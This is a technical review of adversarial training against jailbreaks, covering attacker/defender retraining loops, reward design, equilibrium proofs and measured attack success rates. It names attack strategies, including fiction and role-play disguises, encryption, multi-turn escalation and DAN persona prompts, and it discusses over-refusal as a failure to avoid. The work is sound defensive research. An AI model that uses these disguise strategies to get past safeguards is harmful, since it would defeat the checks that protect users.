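Preference pairs also work poorly for supervised fine-tuning. WildTeaming trained a model on general data plus existing public safety datasets, which were mostly preference data, and used the preferred replies as targets. The model's ASR on plain harmful requests was 66%, worse than the 59% of a model trained on the general data alone. The paper attributes this to the fact that a preferred reply only has to be better than the other one in its pair, so it may not be good enough to imitate.

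In reinforcement learning, a training example needs only a prompt and a way to score replies. The judge rewards the defender for refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one, or finishing the user's task despite an injection. Developers don't have to write example replies, and the defender can learn any reply that scores well. But they must run both the defender and the judge throughout training, and the defender can learn to exploit the judge, as an attacker can.

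The retraining experiments described below all used supervised fine-tuning. *WildTeaming at Scale* lists the choice between supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as an open question, so the published results provide little evidence on whether another method would have done better on the same attacks.

### Which attacks to keep

Failed attacks are useless for some training methods. DPO needs a harmful reply as the rejected example, and a failed attack doesn't produce one. In reinforcement learning, if the defender always handles a prompt well, its replies all earn the same reward and it learns nothing from that prompt. Fine-tuning on written refusals can use any attack, whether or not it worked.

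Most of the supervised experiments didn't limit training to successful attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues trained on all the prompts in their finished grids, about 8% of which had failed. Paulus and colleagues describe no filter on the 2,000 attacks they generated for each defender, although their attackers succeeded on only 62% to 68% of training requests with a single try. The WildTeaming team never tested its attacks on the model it was training. Diao and colleagues did select attacks, choosing those that their verifier predicted would succeed.

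Failed attacks may be worth keeping in the training data because a model's replies vary by chance, so a prompt that failed once may work on the next try. Near misses may also help the defender recognise a wider range of disguises. But each failed attack adds a refusal to the data, possibly where the defender needed no correction. The four teams' main experiments don't compare keeping failed attacks with dropping them, so a developer has to weigh these considerations and how much over-refusal it can accept.

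Whether an attack preserves the original harmful request matters more than whether it is judged successful. In one of Paulus and colleagues' examples, the suffix changed a request for help cyberbullying someone into a question about how to recognise cyberbullying. The defender gave a helpful answer, which a judge that searched for refusal phrases counted as a successful attack. WildTeaming's filter for off-topic rewrites is meant to remove such cases.

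### How much ordinary data to mix in

Samvelyan and colleagues trained only on attacks, without mixing in ordinary data, and the defender's helpfulness, as scored by a reward model, fell by about half a percentage point. They attributed the drop to the lack of helpful examples in the training set and thought that adding some would probably cancel it. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by less than one point. Paulus and colleagues also trained only on attacks, and the general knowledge score fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points. These losses are small, but neither team checked whether the defender had started to refuse harmless requests, which is the more likely damage from training only on refusals.

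WildTeaming's dataset, WildJailbreak, contains plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain harmless and disguised harmless requests. WildTeaming combined 50,000 examples of each type with 300,000 general examples, so one example in five was a refusal. It then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the whole mixture and on versions with some parts missing.

| Safety data added to the general data | ASR, plain harmful requests | ASR, disguised harmful requests | Refusals of disguised harmless requests |
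|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The model trained only on harmful requests resisted nearly every disguised attack, but it also refused more than half of the disguised harmless requests. It had apparently learned to treat a disguise itself as a reason to refuse. On a standard over-refusal test with plainly worded prompts, it refused only slightly more often than the model trained on all four parts (10.0% against 8.8%). Developers who train on disguised attacks therefore need disguised harmless prompts in both their training data and their tests.

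Training on harmless examples also seems to have made the model safer. On a separate set of jailbreak templates written by people, the model trained only on disguised harmful requests had an ASR of 44.3%. Adding disguised harmless requests to the training data lowered it to 16.0%. One possible reason is that a model trained on both kinds in the same disguises has to learn to recognize the underlying request, and that skill carries over to new disguises. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

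They also varied the amount of safety data, using 150,000 general examples to save computing. As few as 2,000 safety examples brought a large improvement, but they needed up to 60,000 to get above 95% on a score that averages resistance to harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones. The researchers had removed refusals from the general data, so the model was learning to refuse almost from scratch. A model that already refuses plain harmful requests may need fewer examples, but it might still need as many to resist a wide range of disguises.

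### What one pass of training achieved

Three of these four studies date from 2024, and all four trained open models with seven or eight billion parameters, some of them already a year old. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current products. The changes in those rates after training are more informative, but they depend heavily on which attacks the researchers used for the test.

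| Study | Defender | Training data | Test attacks | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2-chat 7B | 1,200 attacks | 300 held-out prompts from the same search | 92% | 0.3% |
| | | | PAIR | 14% | 0% |
| | | | The same search, run again on the trained model | 92% | 39% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 2,000 attacks | Same attacker, unseen requests, one try | 43.3% | 0.9% |
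| | Mistral-7B | 2,000 attacks | Same attacker, unseen requests, one try | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Diao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2,000 attacks and 7,000 general examples | Stronger prompts from the same method | 70.4% | 0.4% |
| | | | ReNeLLM | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| | | | CodeChameleon | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | Llama 2 7B | 200,000 safety and 300,000 general examples | Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0% | 14.0% |

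For the last row, "before" refers to the same model trained on the general data alone.

In every study, the ASR fell almost to zero when the test prompts came from the same attacker as the training data, and one or two thousand training examples were enough. This shows that the defender learned to handle new prompts of the same kind. Samvelyan and colleagues held out 300 prompts from separate runs of the search, but those runs used the same ten styles and the same rewriting model, so the held-out prompts were not very different from the 1,200 used for training.

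Protection against other attackers was weaker. Diao and colleagues tested their defender on prompts from ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside another task, such as completing a piece of code. Training on persona questions cut the success of these attacks by more than half, but about one in five still worked. CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request, succeeded slightly more often after training than before, but the difference was only about nine prompts out of 820, so training probably made no difference there. Samvelyan and colleagues' defender did better against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 14% to zero, but it had already resisted most of those attacks before training.

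The defender's general ability changed little in Diao and colleagues' experiment. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, fell from 7.2 to 7.0 out of 10. But MT-Bench wouldn't show whether the defender now refuses the dog owner's question.

The most useful test was to attack the trained model again. Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search for another 2,000 steps against the retrained defender, and 39% of the prompts in the final grids succeeded, down from 92% before retraining. Only one of 300 held-out prompts succeeded, but those were prompts that had worked on the old defender, and the new search could look for ones suited to the retrained model. Paulus and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained their attacker further against the hardened defenders. It became about a third as effective as before, which was still far more effective than the old attacker, whose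 success rates against the same defenders were near zero.

Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of search and retraining to make the defender even more robust, and Paulus and colleagues also suggested alternating between attacker and defender, but neither team ran more than one cycle.

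## Repeating attack and retraining in rounds

Attacks go out of date once developers train on them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) points out that a model trained to resist a fixed set of attacks is still vulnerable to an attacker who changes strategy. For example, when Samvelyan and colleagues searched again after retraining their defender, they found many new attacks that worked on it.

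The kinds of attack that work also change. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, sorted successful attacks by strategy before and after one round of retraining. Fiction and role play were the largest group against the original defender, at about a quarter of the successes. After retraining, their share fell below 5%, and the largest groups were neutral technical wording (24%) and indirect or hypothetical questions (22%). The total number of successes also fell sharply, so these strategies became the largest groups because the training had reduced them less, not because they had become more effective.

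Developers can keep up by working in rounds, retraining both models on each round's attacks and keeping one fixed while the other trains.

### MART step by step

*MART*, by researchers at Meta and the University of Illinois, starts from LLaMA 65B, fine-tuned on about 3,900 examples of ordinary instruction following. One copy becomes the defender and another the attacker. The team also collected about 2,400 hand-written harmful prompts, labelled each by topic and style of attack, and kept roughly 700 of them for testing. Using the rest, they taught the attacker to read one prompt and write another with the same topic and style. Each round then has six steps:

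1. The attacker reads prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes new ones like them.
2. The defender answers the new prompts.
3. Two reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, score each answer for safety and for helpfulness.
4. If the safety score is below a threshold, the attack has worked. The attacker will learn to write this prompt when it reads the earlier prompt that led to it.
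5. If the answer scores above a threshold on both safety and helpfulness, the defender will learn to give that answer to that prompt.
6. The researchers fine-tune both models on their new examples.

Some answers are used to train neither model. For example, the defender flatly refused to write an insulting tweet. The refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was left out of the training data. Excluding such answers should limit over-refusal, because the defender is never trained on the bluntest refusals.

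The defender learns only from its own good answers, so an attack that fools it every time trains the attacker but not the defender. In the first round, the team partly solved this by adding a safety instruction to the prompts, which produced more safe answers to learn from. Once the defender had improved, the instruction made it overcautious, so they stopped using it. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt to find enough good ones.

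The table gives the violation rate, which is the share of replies that the safety reward model scored below 0.5.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the team's own collection | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's collection of human attacks | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

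On the team's held-out prompts, the first round halved the violation rate and the fourth removed only one more percentage point, for a total reduction of 85% as scored by the reward model. Human annotators judging the same test found a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%, or a little over half. The reward model seems to be too harsh on unsafe models and too lenient on safe ones. It also flagged fewer replies than people did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which this loop had not trained, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to the defender learning to score well with the reward model that selected its training data. The human figures are the better measure of how much the loop achieved.

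Helpfulness appeared to fall only slightly. On 480 ordinary questions, the helpfulness score after round 4 was 3–4% lower than after round 1, and on AlpacaEval, a public set of everyday requests, it barely changed. The team relied on the thresholds to limit the loss and added no extra helpfulness data. However, neither evaluation set covers harmless requests that look like attacks.

### Learning from good and bad answers

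Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, objected that MART uses only prompts the defender can already answer safely. Their defender learns from pairs of answers to the same attack, one safe and one risky. To find such pairs, they gave the attacker 5,000 seed prompts per round, each containing three examples of one type of attack. The attacker wrote five attacks per seed and the defender answered each attack five times, which gave the judge, Llama Guard 2, 125,000 replies to assess.

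The team then trained both models with DPO, using the previous round's model as the frozen copy. Each of the attacker's pairs contained a successful and a failed attack from the same seed. The defender trained on 2,000 pairs per round, mixed with 7,000 general pairs in the first round and 14,000 in each of the next two. An attack that succeeds all five times provides no safe answer, so this method also seems to leave out the attacks that the defender handles worst.

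On 2,000 held-out prompts, the attack success rate fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, 11.0% and finally 7.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not help in the first round (67.9%) and reached only 32.9% after the second. These results are useful evidence for preference training, at least with a small amount of safety data and one pass over it. They are weaker evidence against MART, because the scores the team lists for MART are identical to those of its own supervised variant, so the comparison seems to test only the difference in loss.

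Diao and colleagues also tested whether training in rounds matters. They pooled the data from all three rounds and trained the original defender on it once. This defender had an attack success rate of 26.8% and scored 6.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.0% and 7.4 for the defender trained in rounds. Since both defenders saw the same attacks, newer attacks can't explain the gap. One possible reason is that DPO holds the defender close to its frozen copy, and replacing that copy with an improved one each round allows more total change. Another is that the harmful replies from later rounds came from later defenders, so they were less informative about the original defender's mistakes.

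### Attacks that take several turns

An attacker in a conversation can start with innocent questions and approach the harmful request gradually. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a defender against attacks of up to five turns. Their attacker writes a short plan before each message, taking the defender's last reply into account.

Correcting only the reply where the harm appeared would leave alone the earlier replies that led to it. Guo and colleagues instead take a turn in the conversation, produce two alternative replies, and let the conversation continue separately from each. They score both endings for safety and helpfulness and train the defender with the loss

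$$L = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r'\mid s)}\right]-\left(R-R'\right)\right)^2$$

Here $s$ is the conversation so far, $r$ and $r'$ are the two replies, and $R$ and $R'$ are the rewards at the end of the conversations that followed them. The quantity in square brackets is the same as in DPO, and $\eta$ controls how far the defender may move in one round. With $\eta=1$, if the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is zero when the bracket reaches 0.8. If they are 0.9 and 0.8, it only needs to reach 0.1. DPO would treat both cases the same, because it uses only which reply was better. The attacker still trains with DPO, on rewards for success and variety.

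Each of the three rounds used 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. With the small open model Zephyr-7B as defender, the final attacker succeeded 74.5% of the time against the original model and 42.5%, 30.5% and 23.5% of the time after successive rounds. MT-Bench scores hardly changed. The same attacker succeeded 48.5% of the time against a defender trained with the team's version of MART. This comparison favours MTSA because the attacker came from MTSA's own loop, but the MART defender also did worse on an independent set of multi-turn prompts (26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the MTSA defender).

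The evidence on over-refusal is inconsistent. The team's table shows the score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, improving from 0.283 to 0.231 (lower is better). Elsewhere, the team reports that false refusals rose by 5.62%.

### Restarting the defender each round

Wang and colleagues began with a defender that other researchers had hardened by altering its internal representations. Their attacker was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. To prepare it, they had GPT-4o extract strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks. The attacker worked through 4,000 harmful goals, starting with eight attempts at each. When an attempt failed, it analysed why and tried a revised strategy. The researchers fine-tuned it on its successful attempts twice per round.

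The defender's training data combined successful attacks, each paired with a refusal, with 20,000 ordinary conversations. Training restarted from the original model each round instead of continuing from the latest one, and the loop ran for two rounds.

They measured ASR per goal, on 100 new goals with eight attempts each. In the first round, training the attacker raised its ASR from 55% to 73%, and training the defender cut it to 4%. In the second round, the attacker reached 9% and the new defender cut this to 7%, a difference of two goals. By this measure, the second round barely helped. But on a published jailbreak that neither model had trained on, ASR fell from 100% to 96% after one round and 38% after two. The 100% came from a rule-based check, and a language-model judge classified most of those attacks as failures, so some of the improvement may be in replies that only looked harmful.

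The average score on general ability tests stayed at about 56%, but the school mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and the instruction-following score fell from 60.1% to 54.1%. Scores on one coding test and a hate-speech detection test rose.

| Method | Model | Training data in each round | Loss | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MART* | Attacker | Successful prompts, each with the prompt that led to it | Supervised | 4 | Violations on held-out prompts: 31.4% to 4.8% |
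| | Defender | Its own safe and helpful answers | Supervised | | |
| SEAS, by Diao and colleagues | Attacker | A successful and a failed attack from the same seed | DPO | 3 | ASR on held-out prompts: 62.2% to 7.0% |
| | Defender | A safe and a risky answer to the same attack, plus general pairs | DPO | | |
| MTSA, by Guo and colleagues | Attacker | A better and a worse message at the same turn | DPO | 3 | ASR of RedQueen, another group's multi-turn attack: 57.5% to 19.5% |
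| | Defender | Two replies at the same turn, with the rewards at the end | Regression on rewards | | |
| Wang and colleagues | Attacker | All successful attacks | Supervised | 2 | ASR of an outside jailbreak: 100% to 38% |
| | Defender | Successful attacks with refusals, plus ordinary conversations | Supervised, from the original model | | |

These teams used different defenders, judges and test prompts, so the last column can't rank the methods.

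### How many attacks, and which old ones to keep

The rounds in these studies are fairly small, and more data isn't always better. When MART loosened its thresholds to admit more training examples, the defender did not steadily improve, because the extra examples were of lower quality. Small rounds also keep the attacks focused on the defender's current weaknesses. The defender doesn't change during the attack stage, so in a round of 50,000 attacks, the last ones are likely to expose much the same weaknesses as the first few thousand.

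Each round takes more attempts as the defender improves. Collecting 2,000 successful attacks takes about 20,000 attempts when 10% of them work and 200,000 when 1% do. A larger share of the flagged attacks will also be false alarms.

A defender trained only on the newest attacks may forget how to resist older ones. SEAS showed no sign of this over three rounds. The original attacker's success rate fell from 55% to 16%, 6% and then 3%, even though each round's safety data came only from the current attacker. But SEAS built every round's seed prompts from the same collection, so the later attacks may have resembled the early ones enough to prevent forgetting. A loop whose attacks moved from role play to injected emails would be a harder test.

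The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old attacks into the new data. As the archive grows, developers have to choose which ones to replay. In *DACE* (2026), each stored attack has a count $s$ of replays in which it worked and a count $f$ of replays in which it failed, and its estimated threat is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

An attack that has never been replayed starts with a score of 0.5. One that worked in three of four replays scores 0.67, and one that failed all eight scores 0.1. Because the defender keeps changing, the method shrinks the old counts at the start of every round. It then draws a random value around each score, with a wider spread for attacks that have few replays, and replays the attacks with the highest values. As a result, it occasionally replays a little-tested attack.

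*COPA* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, stores each attack with a safe and an unsafe reply. It finds the attacks the defender handles least reliably from the probabilities the defender assigns to these replies, without generating new ones. It replays those attacks more often, but balances the sample across types of attack so that one difficult type doesn't dominate.

### Continuing or starting again

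Wang and colleagues restarted training from the original defender each round to reduce forgetting. Restarting also stops unwanted side effects from building up across rounds, but developers have to keep the old attacks and train on more of them each round.

In SEAS's pooled experiment, training the original defender once on all the data did much worse than continuing to train it in rounds, which is a reason for caution about restarting. But that experiment used DPO. Wang and colleagues used supervised refusals, which don't depend on a frozen copy of the model as DPO does, and their second defender resisted the older attacks well. Restarting may work better with supervised fine-tuning than with DPO, but neither team compared restarting with continuing under both methods.

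In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) continue training from the latest defender in each round. They try several training recipes, which can mix new attacks, replayed examples and general data in different proportions. A recipe's result can become the next defender only if it is safer, still follows instructions well and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The limits on lost instruction-following ability and added refusals are relative to the original model. If they were relative to the previous round's defender, a limit of two points per round would allow a loss of ten points over five rounds.

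### Reading a falling success rate

In a loop, developers most often see the current attacker's success rate against the current defender. This rate can fall because the defender has improved or because the attacker has got stuck.

In MART's last round, the attacker's success rate halved, from 20.3% to 10.2%, probably because the defender improved and the attacker weakened. Violations fell by only about a fifth on the held-out prompts and a twentieth on Anthropic's. If the defender's progress were the whole explanation, violations on these fixed tests would probably have fallen more.

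Diao and colleagues tested every attacker against every defender, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are the results with Llama 3 8B as the starting point for both models:

| | Original defender | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
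| Attacker after round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Falling numbers from left to right along a row mean that the defender is improving against a fixed attacker, and rising numbers down a column mean that the attacker is improving against a fixed defender. The diagonal pairs attackers and defenders from the same round, and ASR there goes from 54.9% to 59.0%, 51.5% and 74.0%. The defender became much harder for every earlier attacker to break, even though the diagonal alone suggests that the loop failed. However, a freshly trained attacker still succeeded about three times in four, which the 7.0% on the held-out prompts doesn't show.

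When the researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as both attacker and defender, each attacker's success rate against the defender from the same round fell from 32.9% to 25.9%, 6.1% and 1.1%. But the attacker improved little after the first round. Its success rate against the original defender rose from 33% to 51% in that round, then only to 56% and 57%, and the last attacker did no better against the final defender than the one before it. The 1.1% could therefore reflect a strong defender, a weak attacker or both. Testing the Llama attacker against the Qwen defender would help to tell, but the researchers report no such test.

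It takes less work to test the attacker on a model outside the loop. Wang and colleagues did this with another hardened model, and the attacker's ASR rose from 39% to 57% and then 60% over the two rounds. The attacker had not become weaker, so its low success rate against the trained defender is better evidence of robustness, at least to that style of attack.

Developers can also try to keep the attacker finding new attacks that work. An attacker that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, therefore lets the attacker practise on an undefended model first. To limit repetition, the loop in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) rejects new attacks that share too much wording with others or already appear in its history, but this can't catch the same trick in new words.

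### When to stop

The MART team stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of new attacks succeeded, too few to provide enough training data. They suggested that further progress would need human attackers or other attack methods. This is a sensible reason to stop using that attacker, but it doesn't show that the defender needs no more training. The SEAS and MTSA teams fixed the number of rounds at three, and Wang and colleagues chose two for convenience.

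Extra rounds usually bring smaller gains. Against ActorAttack, a multi-turn method from another group, the ASR on MTSA's defender fell from 43.5% to 24.5%, then 17.0%, then 12.5%. Wang and colleagues' outside jailbreak is an exception. Nearly all of the improvement came in the second round, so developers who stopped after a disappointing first round would have missed it. A better rule is probably to track a few attacks that never enter training, along with a test of disguised harmless requests, and to stop when further rounds no longer improve defense against those attacks without worsening results on the harmless requests.

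Zheng and colleagues automate something close to this. Their loop ends when no recipe passes the safety and helpfulness checks, or after a preset number of rounds. They tested the final defenders on X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack not used in training, and the average ASR across four models fell from 86.0% to 31.5%. GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the commercial and open models they used for comparison, had an ASR of 56.7%.

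## Training one model to play both attacker and defender

A defender trained in rounds always learns from attacks written for an older version of itself. Developers can avoid this delay by updating attacker and defender in the same training step. Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues did this in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model in both roles. The model disguises a request, answers the disguised version in a separate session, and learns from both.

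### One episode

The researchers drew 26,000 seed prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them plainly harmful and half plainly harmless. Half of each kind go straight to the defender. The rest go first to the attacker, which is the same model with different instructions. It must rewrite harmful seeds to be harder to recognise as harmful while still asking for the same thing, and harmless seeds to look like jailbreaks while remaining harmless. The defender then replies to the rewritten prompt and the episode ends, so the attacker gets only one message.

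Both the attacker and the defender reason before writing their message, in a marked section that the other never sees. If the attacker plans to hide a phishing request in a crime novel, the defender sees the novel but not the plan. WildGuard, the judge, also ignores the reasoning and gives its usual three labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

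### The rewards

Those labels determine most of the reward. The attacker's harm and refusal terms are the defender's with the sign reversed, so those terms are zero-sum.

| Term | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Plus for a harmless reply, minus for a harmful one | The opposite |
| Refusal | Plus for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, minus for the reverse | The opposite |
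| Format | Plus if the reasoning and the answer are properly separated, minus otherwise | The same rule, applied to its own output |
| Faithfulness | None | Plus if the rewritten prompt is still harmful or harmless like its seed, minus otherwise |

Liu and colleagues give the sizes of these terms as symbols, not numbers. Suppose each is worth one point, and the harmful seed asks for a convincing phishing email. The attacker rewrites the request as a scene from a novel, WildGuard still labels the prompt harmful, and the defender writes the email. The defender gets −1 for harm, −1 for failing to refuse and +1 for format, a total of −1. The attacker gets +1 on each of its four terms, a total of 4. If the defender had refused, it would have scored 3 and the attacker 0.

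Now suppose the seed asks how to kill a frozen computer process, and the attacker rewrites it in menacing language. If the defender refuses, it gets +1 because a refusal does no harm, −1 because the prompt was harmless, and +1 for format, for a total of 1. The attacker scores 2. If the defender explains how to stop the process, it scores 3 and the attacker scores 0. Over the two seeds, a defender that always refuses averages 2 points, while one that refuses only the harmful seed averages 3.

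The rewards also limit which attacks the loop can teach the defender to resist. Suppose the phishing request is so well disguised that WildGuard labels the prompt harmless, and the defender writes the email. The attacker gains a point for the harmful reply, but loses one on the refusal term and another for an apparently unfaithful rewrite. Its total is 0, the same as for a failed attack. The attacker scores highest with disguises that fool the defender but not WildGuard, so the loop does little to train it to find disguises that fool both.

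### Learning from opposite rewards

The training algorithm makes an output more likely if its reward was better than average and less likely if it was worse, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The researchers found that they had to normalize rewards separately for the attacker and the defender, so they subtract the role's mean reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation of that role's rewards.

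The likely reason is that, with one average for both roles, a failed attack would push the model away from that attack as strongly as a successful one would push it towards repeating it. Suppose the defender wins 90% of episodes, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The shared average would be 0, so a successful attack would count for 1 and a failed one for −1. With separate averages, the defender's mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation 0.6, so a win counts for 0.33 and a loss for −3. For the attacker, a success counts for 3 and a failure for −0.33. A successful attack therefore has nine times the weight of a failed one in both roles.

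Reinforcement learning on these rewards alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. To prevent this, the researchers added a supervised loss on 30,000 harmless prompts, half from WildJailbreak and half from a general-purpose dataset. The original model wrote replies to these prompts, then wrote a line of reasoning that might have led to each reply. With this loss, the score was 38.1%.

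However, the researchers ran self-play without hidden reasoning or the supervised loss, and that version scored 37.7%. Training the defender alone, with reasoning, lowered the score to 22.5%. So the damage seems to come mainly from teaching the model to reason in the new format. For this model, the simpler version also resisted disguised attacks better than the full method, although it answered slightly fewer harmless requests. Hidden reasoning mattered more for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered only 52.8% of disguised harmless requests when trained without it, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

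### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In the game they analyse, an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe reply scores zero or more. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. A refusal is always safe, and the researchers assume it scores zero. The theorem states that a defender at equilibrium replies safely to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

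Write $V(A,D)$ for the average score when attacker $A$ plays defender $D$, and $A^*$ and $D^*$ for the pair at equilibrium. The proof has three steps:

1. Let $D_0$ be a defender that refuses everything. It never scores below zero, so $V(A^*,D_0)\ge 0$.
2. At equilibrium, the defender can't gain by switching to $D_0$, so $V(A^*,D^*)\ge V(A^*,D_0)\ge 0$.
3. Suppose some prompt $x$ made $D^*$ reply unsafely and score −1. The attacker could then send only $x$ and bring the average down to −1. That would be an improvement for the attacker, which is impossible at equilibrium. So no such prompt exists.

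The third step extends the result to attacks that never appeared in training, and it depends on the attacker being able to find any weakness that exists.

### How much the theorem guarantees

"Safe" in the theorem means that the judge gives a score of at least zero. If WildGuard consistently misses some kind of harmful reply, a defender at equilibrium can give that kind of reply every time.

The proof also treats the defender's response to a prompt as fixed. A language model samples its replies, so the third step bounds only the average score on each prompt. For example, a defender that scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time averages 0.35, which is above zero even though the defender is sometimes unsafe.

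A defender can also meet the theorem's condition by refusing everything. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on Self-RedTeam, prove that constant refusal is an optimal strategy in a game that scores only safety, despite being useless. In the theorem's own game, a good answer can score above zero, so constant refusal is a poor strategy against an attacker that sends harmless questions. But if the attacker chooses to send only requests for which refusing is the best reply, a defender that refuses everything cannot improve its score by changing, and the pair is an equilibrium. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues instead propose finding the defender with the best worst-case helpfulness among those that never fail.

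Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds are a practical answer to this problem. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) describes another method in which one model plays both roles and a judge scores replies from 1 to 5. Refusals and safe redirections both get the best score, so the score alone gives the defender no incentive to be helpful.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training will reach one. As evidence that training gets close, they point out that the defender ends up giving harmless replies nearly 100% of the time. But that rate was measured only against its own attacker. The trained models still failed often against other attacks, so they were not at the equilibrium.

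The appendix also covers the format and faithfulness terms, which are not part of the zero-sum game because both sides can earn the format reward at once. The researchers treat these terms as soft versions of rules that limit each side's strategies. If the penalty for breaking a rule were infinite, the game would be the original one with fewer strategies allowed. A large enough finite penalty should give a solution close to that of the restricted game. The researchers do not show that their penalties were large enough.

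They also write that the theorem applies unchanged to the game with rules, but the proof does not carry over directly. Under the rules, the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which excludes the defender $D_0$ used in the first step. The attacker must also remain able to write harmless prompts, which may exclude an attacker that sends only $x$. The proof can probably be repaired. The first step can use a defender that refuses only harmful prompts and answers the others safely. In the third step, the attacker can send $x$ some of the time, which would still lower the average.

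The proof also depends on the sizes of the reward terms. If the harm and refusal terms are equal, a harmful reply to a prompt labelled harmless scores −1 + 1 = 0, so the proof doesn't rule it out. The harm term must be larger for all harmful replies to score below zero. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for training both sides together, but it guarantees nothing about any particular trained model.

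### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) had already described attack and defence as a zero-sum game, the Red Teaming Game, in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. They used separate models for the two sides and tried to measure how far the models were from equilibrium.

They began with one attacker and one defender, both based on the same three-billion-parameter chat model. In each iteration, they trained a new attacker against a mixture of the existing defenders, then a new defender against a mixture of the existing attackers. They added both to their collections, played the attackers against the defenders, and calculated the equilibrium mixtures of the models collected so far, which they used for training in the next iteration. Because old attackers stay in the collection, a defender that forgets how to resist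 one of them can lose to it again. Self-RedTeam has no such collection and trains only against the current attacker.

Ma and colleagues measured exploitability, which is how much each side could gain by switching to its best response while the other stayed the same, added together:

$$\text{Expl}(A,D)=\Big[\max_{A'}U_A(A',D)-U_A(A,D)\Big]+\Big[\max_{D'}U_D(A,D')-U_D(A,D)\Big]$$

Here $U_A$ and $U_D$ are the payoffs to the attacker and the defender, based on a model that scores how toxic each reply is. Exploitability is zero at an exact equilibrium, and it fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. In practice, estimating the maximum means training another model to find the best response, and if that training misses a stronger attack, the estimated exploitability will be too low. The researchers also prove that their procedure converges to an approximate equilibrium, but the proof relies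 on finding near-best responses in the same way.

Each conversation had three turns, with the opening message taken from a set written by people. The defender's rate of toxic replies to these opening messages fell from 52% to 1%. In the later turns, where the trained attackers wrote the messages, the rate ended at about 10%. The attacker improved too. The final version succeeded against the untrained defender about 70% of the time, up from 40% for the original. These figures come from a small model from 2023, and the defender earned nothing for being helpful, so it could also have won by refusing everything.

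A similar test of Self-RedTeam would be to freeze the trained defender and train a new attacker against it, but Liu and colleagues don't report doing this. Diao and colleagues ran this kind of test on a defender trained in three rounds, and the new attacker succeeded about three times in four.

### What self-play training achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The four with normal safety training improved by an average of 33% to 45% relative to their starting results across nine tests of refusing harmful requests. For comparison, the researchers also trained each defender with the same judge and supervised loss but no attacker. The table gives attack success rates on the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak and on DAN, a set of jailbreaks in which the user tells the model to adopt an unrestricted persona.

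| Model | WildJailbreak: untrained | Defender only | Self-play | DAN: untrained | Defender only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
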